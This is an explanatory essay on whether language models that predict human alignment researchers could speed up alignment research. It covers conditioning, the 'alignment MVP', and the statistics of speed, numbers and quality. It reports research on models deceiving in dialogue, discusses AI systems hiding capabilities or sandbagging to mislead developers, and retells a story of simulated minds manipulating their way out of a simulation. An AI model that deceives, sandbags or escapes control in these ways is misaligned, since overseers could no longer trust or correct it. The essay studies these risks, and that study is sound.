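# Does speeding up alignment research require better-than-human research quality?

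## Alignment research and the idea of asking a predictor to do it

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment research looks for ways to do this and to check whether they have worked. One proposal for speeding it up is to have a language model predict what human alignment researchers would write, and to run the model much faster than the researchers could work. How much this would help depends on what alignment research is short of, and people in the field disagree about that.

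### Two examples of alignment research

Some alignment research works like the rest of machine learning, in that researchers choose a fault, measure it, train the model, and measure again. They can study deception this way. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) staged conversations between two language models. In one scenario, one model plays a seller who knows five facts about a house, and the other plays a buyer who has to rely on what the seller says. After each of the seller's remarks, a third model estimates what the buyer now believes, and the score is the gap between those beliefs and the facts. A seller who calls a small house "quite spacious" scores badly, even though the phrase is too vague to be a plain lie.

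Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four scenarios and found deception in about 26% of turns, although nobody had told the models to deceive. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which strengthens the answers that human raters prefer, still deceived at an average rate of 43%. The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with a reward that penalised deception, and it deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. Because the scoring model could be wrong about what counts as deceptive, they compared several measures of deception with human judgements, and their own matched best. A further experiment could test whether the training also reduces deception in other kinds of conversation.

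Other alignment research has no such loop. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what a system might be trying to do, so researchers would like to say what it means for a system to have a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how far the mouse is pursuing the cheese, they first take a family of imaginary mice that pursue it with every possible degree of competence and are otherwise as random as they can be. From the family they pick the mouse that best predicts the real one (here, the one that also succeeds 80% of the time). Then they ask how much better it predicts than a coin toss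 would, using the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse really does:

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

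Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but it is open to dispute whether the number measures having a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it wants the cheese now or would settle for having it later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, the mouse would take the same path under any of these goals. Adding a second piece could distinguish two of them, but the goal can always be described more finely. They also add a second mouse, whose best move depends on what the first one does, and find that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a better or worse fit between a formal model and the thing it models.

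More data does not obviously help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent in a grid world that contains a key but no door. The key is useless, but its presence systematically affected the agent's behaviour. This effect could be described as a goal of getting the key or as a habit left over from text in which keys open doors, and the experiment does not show which description is right. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) still lists whether two different ways of writing down a goal capture the same behaviour as a foundational question.

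Empirical alignment research is work that experiments can check, such as the deception study. Conceptual alignment research rests mainly on argument and judgement, as in the dispute about the mouse. Carlsmith makes nearly the same distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, but groups formal proof with experiment because both give a reader a way to check the result. A single paper can contain both kinds of work by this test. For example, readers can check the theorems in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* but not the claim that those theorems are about goals.

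### Language models as predictors

A predictor, or predictive model, outputs what would most likely be observed given what it has been shown. Language models begin as predictors of text. In pre-training, developers show the model a vast body of writing and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) compares this with predicting the pictures from a set of cameras. The language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write, their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it into training data. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts their writing very well needs some internal model of the world as well as the writer.

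Conditioning means giving a predictor a prompt, or some fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), that selects the situation whose outputs it should predict. The prompt works as evidence. If *w* stands for a possible state of the world, an ideal predictor does the following:

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{w} P(\text{continuation} \mid w, \text{prompt})\, P(w \mid \text{prompt})$$

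The prompt makes the model give more weight to situations in which such a text would appear, and the model continues with whatever would probably follow in those situations. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. These inferences depend on the information the model already has. Given that Evan Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

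Conditioning selects by likelihood, not merit. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an early statement of the proposal that credits the strategy to the pseudonymous writer Janus, gives the example that a request for many paperclips yields a person going to a shop to buy them, not a machine that converts everything into paperclips. This is a large part of why the approach looked safer than building a system to maximise some measure of good research. It also means that a good answer comes out only if a good answer would probably have appeared. In addition, one can condition only on observations, never directly on facts. A prompt can specify a document that claims to contain a proof, or even one with admiring reviews from specialists, but it cannot specify that the proof is correct.

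Within those limits, the technique could do a lot. One could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask it to predict what will be on the researcher's desk a year later. To answer well, the model would have to predict the year of work in between.

The proposal took shape in 2022 and 2023. The leading assistants of 2026 also start out as next-word predictors, but developers then train them further, by reinforcement learning among other methods, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes. It is unsettled whether the result is still a predictor. A related view, the "persona selection model", is still in use. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Janus's writing of 2022.

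### The "full solution" prompt

Hubinger and colleagues tried the crudest form of this idea. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had tuned with RLHF only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word at every step. The output was an essay about the problem rather than a solution. It began with a statement that, unfortunately, there is no single solution, followed by advice to define the system's goals and then develop a framework that includes ethical considerations.

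This was quite a good prediction. Nobody had solved alignment, so a document with that title on the internet would be far more likely to discuss what a solution might involve than to contain one. It is unclear whether the model could have done better, since it was prompted only for the most likely text under that heading, not for its best work.

They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. This time the text had no disclaimer and described the report as presenting a full solution, including a set of principles and strategies. The label had shifted the prediction from a typical essay to the kind of document a specialist group would publish, which is more likely to contain a real attempt at a solution, or at least a claim to have made one.

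The printed sample only announces what the report will cover, so it shows a change in the kind of document but is not evidence about the quality of the research. Hubinger and colleagues point out that they had elicited a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve alignment, which need not be the model's best attempt at solving it. There was only one sample of each kind, though both were first tries rather than picked from several. The model had also gone through RLHF, which makes the results harder to interpret. At zero temperature, its purely pre-trained predecessor mostly produced repetition and memorised passages, though it too seemed to treat the bare title as a poor sign that a solution would follow.

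An earlier draft of the paper used a future date in place of the ARC label, on the theory that research from the future would be better. Hubinger and colleagues removed the example after further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real. GPT-3.5 tended to write what someone today would write if they were pretending to be in the future. A related model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but might classify the same article as authentic when it was dated 2100.

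A model asked to predict what people today would plausibly produce will not outperform them, even if it can do the task better than any person. It therefore matters whether the kind of work people produce is enough for alignment.

### What the researchers of 2022 disagreed about

Ian McKenzie put a version of this question to alignment researchers in 2022. He sorted "automating alignment research" into three overlapping levels, with less human involvement at each step:

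- **Level 1:** AI systems help people work faster, for example by brainstorming, completing text and code, or summarising papers.
- **Level 2:** AI systems make original contributions, such as an insight into the nature of intelligence, a problem that everyone had overlooked, or an entire alignment proposal.
- **Level 3:** an aligned AI system builds its own successor, and does all the research needed to make sure that the successor is aligned too.

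McKenzie judged the systems of 2022 to be firmly at Level 1. That assessment is now out of date for empirical work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that propose, run and refine their own training methods against deception and nine other faults.

McKenzie conducted the interviews as conversations and then summarized the five people's views. Three of them reviewed their summaries, Richard Ngo edited and endorsed his, and Nate Soares's was published unreviewed. One interviewee later explained that he had talked mostly about the difficulty of predicting researchers because he expected the others to leave that topic out. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion was. McKenzie also regretted not collecting numerical estimates of the speed-up each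 person expected.

He found no consensus on how much automation could speed the field up, partly because people disagreed about how hard alignment insights are to generate. Perhaps a system must thoroughly understand how minds work before it can contribute anything original. Soares takes a similar position, as he thinks the hard parts require a higher grade of cognition than most engineering. Or perhaps useful insights can come from cleverly combining what different researchers have already written, in which case a good predictor of those researchers might produce them fairly soon.

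### The question

Suppose a predictor could quickly produce a lot of alignment research that was as good as people's but no better. Would that be enough to solve alignment in the time available, or does a solution require research that people could not do?

One answer is that alignment research is short of researcher hours, meaning competent human-level work by people or machines. On this view, humans are capable of the necessary steps, but too few people are taking them. Chen and colleagues say human researcher time is the bottleneck in their own area, because someone has to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix generalises without damaging the model's other abilities. However, they are writing about faults that already have public benchmarks, which they explicitly contrast with problems that are hard to supervise, so their evidence for this answer does not bear on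 the dispute about the mouse.

The rival answer is that alignment research is short of insight. If the missing ideas are beyond the max-human level (roughly the best that any group of people could do under ideal conditions in a reasonable time), then a faithful prediction of human researchers will not contain them, however many copies one runs. In a milder version, a few people could find the ideas but almost nobody else can, so the average simulated researcher adds little. Both answers can be right about different parts of the field, if empirical work lacks research hours and conceptual work lacks ideas.

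A third possibility is that the field lacks reliable judgement about which research is correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute point to tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a system far more capable than the one tested. Another is combining many findings that depend on the same assumptions. A predictor could supply fifty definitions of a goal in an afternoon, but someone would still have to decide which of them a safety assessment can rely on. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes at this stage could lead people to deploy a misaligned system because they believed it was safe, even if none of the AI systems that did the research had tried to sabotage the research.

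## What "better than human" means: speed, numbers and quality

Simulated researchers could outdo human ones by thinking faster, working in far larger numbers, or having ideas that no person would have. Nick Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about that chapter, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that interact. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not beat them at the things they can do. The post compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

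Bostrom has systems far beyond people in mind, but the distinction also applies to modest improvements. A model that predicts human researchers well would provide speed and numbers almost automatically, because developers could run many copies of it at high speed. It is much less clear that it would provide better-than-human quality.

### Three imaginary research teams

If developers could run one top alignment researcher at 100 times normal speed, a project that needs five years of pure thought would take about 18 days, and the researcher could do a century of work in one calendar year. This is serial time, so each step can build on the one before. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes a more extreme example from Bostrom, in which a simulated brain runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

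The rest of the world does not speed up with the researcher, so a week-long training run feels to them like almost two years. In work like the deception study, where every idea has to go through training and measurement, the real gain might therefore be much smaller than a factor of 100. Working out what it means for a mouse to have a goal mostly takes thought, so the gain there might be close to the full factor. But speed helps only if the researcher lacked time, and one who starts with the wrong picture of what a goal is could spend the whole century elaborating it.

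A million average researchers at normal speed are a different resource. In a year, 100 people put in as many hours as the one fast researcher, but none of them gets more than a year of serial time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. The post concludes that a fast enough single mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. It considers the counterexample that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. This reply may be inadequate, because people often fail to notice which of their assumptions they should vary.

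A million researchers could greatly advance the deception work by trying every plausible training method in every scenario and checking one another's results. In the passage Chen quotes, Bostrom says that collective intelligence does best on problems that break readily into parts that people can solve in parallel and verify independently. The question about the mouse has no obvious parts of this kind. A million average researchers would produce many definitions of a goal, and all of them might fail for the same reason.

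The last team is a single mind that works at ordinary speed and sees what no person could. Bostrom explains this kind of superiority by comparing people with other animals, and people who have some cognitive ability with people who lack it. Some of what this mind sees may be ideas that nobody would find but many people could follow, as most students can follow proofs they would never have discovered. A human reader could check those ideas. There may also be ideas that people could not follow even with help, which a human reader would have to take on trust.

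### A ladder of research quality

"Better than human" also depends on which humans one has in mind. It helps to separate five levels:

1. The median researcher, meaning what a typical competent person in the field would write.
2. The best existing text on the problem.
3. The best living researcher, who may be able to write something better than anything yet published.
4. The max-human level, the ceiling for any conceivable group of people.
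5. Work beyond any human society.

The order is not perfectly strict, since the best existing text may be by a dead researcher whom no living one can match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses only the median human, the "max human" and anything beyond any conceivable human society. The two levels added here matter because a model could easily write something better than every existing paper on a neglected question without being better than the people who might have worked on that question.

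The max-human level is higher than it may sound. *Conditioning Predictive Models* defines it as what a team of very able people, who need not exist, could do without obstacles in a set time, such as five years. The paper also allows for predicting "augmented" humans. It expresses the hope that the first language models able to transform the world will still fall below this level, so that people can use them to help align later models. The paper regards requests above this level as unsafe because a predictor would predict that an AI had written the answer.

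The five-year limit in this definition matters because a simulated group running at 100 times normal speed would reach it in 18 days and could then keep working. If the group reached a result after 80 years of simulated work, that result would be above the max-human level as defined, even though nobody in the group had become any cleverer. A problem can therefore exceed the level because it takes too long or because it is too hard, and only a problem that is too hard requires better research quality. Elsewhere the paper describes the level as anything that any conceivable human or group of humans could do, with no time limit. By that description, the 80-year result would be within the level.

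In the strict sense, output is superhuman only if it is beyond the max-human level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends its approach for "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities", and its example of a slightly superhuman task is extracting the results of a long serial research process from a predicted world. Those results could go well beyond any existing text and still be within reach of some ideal group of people, so they might not be superhuman in the strict sense.

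According to a footnote in the same paper, repeatedly simulating worlds full of "narrowly superhuman" minds does not take a system beyond narrowly superhuman intelligence, however much time passes inside those worlds. The paper applies the label to individual tasks, so more output of the same difficulty does not change it. This is more a choice of definition than an argument, and it leaves open whether enough moderately difficult tasks could add up to solving a very hard one.

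### How numbers can imitate quality

If a thousand people attempt a problem and a reader sees only the best attempt, its author will look exceptional. A user can get the same effect from a predictor by sampling many times and keeping the best result, since each sample is drawn from the range of things people might plausibly have written.

To see how much this gains, suppose that the quality of an attempt follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure quality in standard deviations above the mean. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the height of the curve at quality $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one attempt falls below $x$. For the best of $N$ independent attempts to land at $x$, one attempt has to land there and the other $N-1$ have to fall below it. The expected quality of the best attempt is therefore:

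$$E[\text{best of } N] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

| Number of attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

The first few extra attempts raise the expected best a lot, but later ones add much less. The expected best of $N$ attempts is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and this limit grows very slowly. A thousandfold increase, from a thousand attempts to a million, adds about 1.6 standard deviations. A field with 1,000 researchers already has the best of 1,000, so simulating another 1,000 people like them would raise that best only slightly.

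Raising the average quality of attempts is much more powerful than making more of them. If a solution requires an attempt six standard deviations above the mean, about one attempt in a billion is good enough. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the same solution is only five above it, and about one attempt in 3.5 million is good enough. Raising the mean that much therefore helps as much as making roughly 290 times as many attempts. For a predictor, this would mean finding a prompt that selects better researchers. The "ARC Technical Report" label was meant to do that, but it may only have selected more confident ones.

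These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes all of them. If the model misunderstands something, it will probably repeat the mistake in most of its drafts. If the correlation in quality between any two drafts is 0.9, only a tenth of the variance comes from differences between drafts, and the gain from selection is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. The best of a million such drafts is then expected to be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of ten independent drafts.

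Selection also works only if someone can recognise the best attempt, since a reader who picks at random gets an average one. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thinks this has already limited human science, because a scientific community can notice and spread only so much work, however many geniuses it contains. The commenter points out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far more numerous trained composers have not included a thousand Mozarts. Others reply that such times and places were chosen because they had a Newton or an Aristotle, or that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. One of them notes that the historical record fits several of these explanations, so it is weak evidence that larger numbers fail to produce better researchers.

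A more basic limit is that adding researchers may never produce the solution, because they may all lack some necessary concept. Modeling research quality as a normal distribution rules out this possibility by assumption, since the curve never reaches zero and enough draws will therefore exceed any level of quality.

### Can speed and numbers always replace quality?

In principle, speed and numbers can replace quality for some problems. A person with paper and enough patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, including one that lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each is a valid proof of a given statement. Anyone who followed that program for long enough would find a proof, if one exists in the chosen formal system, without any insight.

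The time required makes this useless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings that are 100 symbols long. A million researchers working at 100 times normal speed would reduce the time by a factor of $10^{8}$, which is still as long as one researcher at normal speed would take to check $10^{162}$ strings. The method also needs a mechanical test for success, and nobody has such a test for whether a definition of a goal is right.

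Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a more attractive case for the value of time. It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. Over about a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid. Then they stop for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers spend the decade developing theories about what the grid depicts. They also show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid fits one of the two leading theories and counts against the other. The third forces a major revision, and by the fifth the grids look almost exactly as expected.

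The people eventually work out that they live in a simulation, and that the beings sending the message are not very bright. They learn their senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and get someone outside to mix the ingredients for tiny machines. The contact takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside, who are therefore thinking roughly 60 billion times faster.

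Yudkowsky's moral is mainly that even Einstein made very inefficient use of the data he had. He argues that a superintelligence watching video of an apple falling would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But the story also suggests that recognisably human minds could do a great deal with enough time. In the last line, Yudkowsky attributes the victory to being smarter as well as faster, which makes it harder to separate the effect of speed from that of intelligence. This is less of a problem than it first appears, because the story makes Einsteins a thousand times as common without making them any better than Einstein, and a population a thousand times as large would have just as many.

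The story is limited evidence because its author decides that the physicists succeed. Its puzzle also favours producing many ideas, since a new grid arrives every ten years and the civilisation can use it to rule out wrong theories. Empirical alignment research resembles this to some extent, but the dispute about the mouse has no comparable source of new data to settle it.

The usual objection is that many people could study for a century and still not prove a hard theorem, because they would keep trying the kinds of step that occur to them and miss the key one. Vinge makes a similar point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman, and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He clearly expects that it would not, unless the mind were first rewired.

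Vinge thinks speed has some value. He argues that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. However, people can already persuade guards, so extra time lets the prisoner do it better. He also guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years.

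The comparison with dogs probably overstates the case against speed. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn, teach it to the next generation, and follow methods that others invented, so a human civilisation with more time also gets new tools and new people. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after it was stated, using mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's day. Time helped enormously, but most of Wiles's contemporaries would not have found the proof even with the same tools and a few quiet years. Simulating a whole field for 350 years is therefore much more likely to succeed than simulating one member of it for that long, provided that the simulated field keeps producing people who think differently.

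According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast or numerous group of human-level researchers could therefore also get round the limit by building a mind of higher quality and asking it for the missing idea. That would be a reasonable plan in most sciences, but alignment researchers would first need grounds for trusting the mind they had built. If the missing idea is how to get those grounds, they cannot find it this way.

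## The case that alignment lacks researcher hours

The case that alignment lacks researcher hours depends on five claims. Few people work on alignment, and much of what they do is ordinary engineering and experiment. This work adds up over time. AI systems will be able to do much of it cheaply. Those systems need only be good enough to align slightly stronger successors, which can then align theirs. If all five claims are true, a predictor that matches human researchers could be enough to speed up alignment research.

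### The alignment MVP

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this argument its best-known form in 2022. He argues that humanity can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may not be among them. He therefore proposes a smaller goal, which is to build an AI system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He calls this system an alignment MVP, after the "minimal viable product" that a company builds before the full one.

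Leike thinks an AI system that speeds up alignment research has to be more capable than the models of 2022 but does not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try more things in parallel. He asks how good the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would be, and then the best of a million. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed and the ideas are independent, the best of a million would be about 2.4 standard deviations better than the best of 100. Someone or something would still have to pick out the best idea, but Leike thinks judging an idea is much easier than coming up with one, though some of his critics disagree.

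He also expects an MVP to be easier to align than a general-purpose system. An MVP can do research without acting in the world or using the open internet, and it does not have to share everything it has learned, as long as it sometimes contributes something useful.

He thinks the main drawback is that a system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, and might speed up that research more than alignment research. He answers that machine-learning research will be automated anyway, so an MVP would not change the overall pace. This is a reasonable defence of building one, but it does not show that alignment research would keep up with capabilities research.

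Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" and sets the bar at the level of top human experts in all the cognitive tasks that alignment research involves. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people alone to build an aligned superintelligence, and now thinks this was the wrong question. People who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, but people might be able to build the MVP and then need its help with the rest. Even if people could do everything themselves, he expects the route through an MVP to be faster and more likely to succeed on the same budget. He points out that everyone likewise assumes human researchers will automate the work of making AI more capable before superintelligence is built, rather than build it directly.

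Aiming at top-human ability also lowers the standard that the humans in charge have to meet, because work at the level of a very good colleague is easier to check than work far beyond that level. An MVP in Carlsmith's sense does not require people to withdraw, since they could keep reviewing the research as it appears and step in only when they see a problem.

The logical part of this argument is sound, but it concerns what is possible much more than how long it would take. People who could align a superintelligence given fifty years could also build an MVP in that time, but that doesn't help much if they have only five years.

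### How few people work on alignment

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The count covers staff at organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute a lot to it, so it misses many academics. Some of the numbers for included groups are also low. The table lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center replied that the right figure was nearer 18.

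A 2026 estimate for four large companies is higher but rougher. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg columnist's article in Mint, reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one.

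The 2025 analysis lists only 85 people at those three companies combined. Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Most of that work is valuable, but little of it is the kind of alignment research an MVP would do.

Both numbers may already be out of date. In October 2026 LinkedIn reported that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. That figure covers policy and product safeguards as well as technical research, and it measures demand rather than researchers hired. Over the longer run, the number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. One commenter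 on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guesses that the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year. If so, alignment's share of the workforce is shrinking even though the field is growing.

Leike's better evidence for a shortage of hours is that the field has many more promising projects than people to carry them out. The field's small size is weaker evidence, because 600 people might do as well as 6,000 if alignment depends on a single idea. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano adds that society has put very little total effort into the problem, so its failure to solve it so far reveals little about how hard it is. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism he thinks rests largely on Yudkowsky's own experience of working on the problem. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, failed to find a formula for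 "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Christiano considers this weak evidence that the idea is unworkable, since MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

Yet Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever is tractable, so the shortage of useful hours is worse than you would guess from the headcount. AI labour could drift in the same direction much faster.

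### Ordinary experiments that add up

Leike says most time spent on empirical alignment research looks like time spent on machine learning in general. Carlsmith compares this research to normal science, such as biology or physics. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Another is a 2023 study in which Burns and colleagues tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model. Such experiments take skill and imagination, but a good research group can plan them, divide the work, and build on the results.

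Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment researchers are in some ways better placed than biologists because they can inspect and alter every part of the systems they study, and their experiments run at computer speed. These experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities research. He warns that they could need more if the ordinary first stage of training turned out to produce dangerous models and researchers had to keep repeating it in different ways.

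Carlsmith assumes that the full path to a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual work, such as new threat models and overall safety arguments. He claims only that people can probably build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances of the kind that experiments cannot check. This may sound circular, since the MVP would then have to do conceptual work that its makers could not. Carlsmith answers that one can build an AI that does physics without first doing a lot of physics.

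That answer is fair but incomplete. A new definition of what it means for a mouse to have a goal can't be checked against experiments the way an AI physicist's predictions can.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the comparison with normal science is that other scientists learn from their failures, while the first serious failure with a powerful AI could leave no chance to try again. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures and standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet. They can also study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Christiano thinks the main problem is that nothing forces anyone to do this work. Companies can probably build profitable products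 without solving alignment, so neglecting it will not hurt their business until it is too late.

Some researchers have since become much more relaxed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage. Leike, now at Anthropic, also argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Yudkowsky still fears there is too little time to do so.

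Garriga-Alonso's argument supports the claim that experiments add up, but it also weakens the case for automating them, because if current methods are already sufficient, alignment is not very short of researcher hours either.

### Whether AI help comes before AI danger

Cheap AI labour is useful only if it arrives before AI that could take control away from people. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky probably underestimates how much AI will help before then. He expects AI systems to suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, all in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

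This expectation depends on how AI improves itself. Christiano expects self-improvement to look like ordinary research and development, with AI systems gradually taking over the work people do now. In that case, there is no threshold at which a system suddenly becomes able to improve itself. Yudkowsky, as Christiano reads him, expects very fast self-improvement to begin before AI systems make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. If that were right, people would have to do the important alignment work themselves.

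A system might also be able to help but hide its ability until it was strong enough to cause trouble. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so training selects against systems that hold back, and people should see slightly less impressive achievements before they see dangerous ones. This argument is more persuasive for tasks that developers train on and can score. Training would barely penalize an AI that held back only on conceptual alignment research.

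Christiano originally wrote that AI systems could make human contributions to alignment obsolete while remaining subhuman in many ways, because they are so fast and cheap. He withdrew the claim after a commenter called this a very high bar. He still thought such systems might contribute a lot compared with people, but now expected the two to have different strengths and to build on each other's work. The corrected version still supports the hours view, though the remaining human work could be a bottleneck.

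Christiano also discusses the idea behind the predictor proposal, that developers could build powerful systems by training them to imitate human thought. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot work because too much of human thinking is never written down. Christiano finds that objection plausible but far from obvious. In 2022 he gave a roughly 50% chance that imitation would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world.

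Carlsmith imagines an AI trained on enough work by a researcher he calls Bob to reliably produce new work of the same quality. If people could also trust it to keep doing so where they could not check the results, it would be a quick route to an alignment MVP. He considers it very much an open question whether this can work without access to Bob's thoughts, and whether Bob has written enough. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, so AI labour could run short where human labour is already scarce.

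### A five- to tenfold speed-up without new ideas

In an online exchange between alignment researchers, one of them considered a hypothetical AI that could do machine-learning tasks that take about a week, without supervision, but had no interesting ideas of its own. He thought that such systems, if they were cheap and fast enough, could plausibly speed up safety work by a factor of 5 to 10. Calculators sped up research without being able to do it, and AI systems likewise would not need to match people at everything until people wanted to defer to them completely.

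Another researcher replied that this might be true of some safety work, but that "real alignment" requires a person to reach a deep understanding of intelligence and agency. He argued that a five- to tenfold gain would require more than 90% of the work needed to reach that understanding to consist of week-long machine-learning tasks, and that it probably does not.

The 90% figure comes from the work that remains. Let $p$ be the share of the total working time that people can hand to AI. Let $c$ be the human time that each delegated hour still costs in explaining the task, studying the results and correcting mistakes. If the AI's own working time is negligible, the speed-up is

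$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + cp}$$

If delegated work takes no human time, a fivefold speed-up requires delegating 80% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up requires 90%. If each delegated hour still takes six minutes of human time, those figures rise to 89% and 100%. If only half the work is suitable for delegation, the speed-up cannot exceed twofold, however fast the AI is. So the reply is roughly right about the arithmetic, and the dispute is about what to count in the total.

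The two researchers disagree about what alignment research needs to achieve. The critic thinks solving alignment means reaching a particular kind of understanding, so a thousand competent experiments that do not lead there contribute almost nothing. The proponent has a long list of things that would each reduce the risk, such as making AI systems less likely to intentionally mislead their testers, and does not think any single body of work is necessary. He guessed that huge amounts of "relatively unenlightened" machine-learning research, done very well at the right time, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%.

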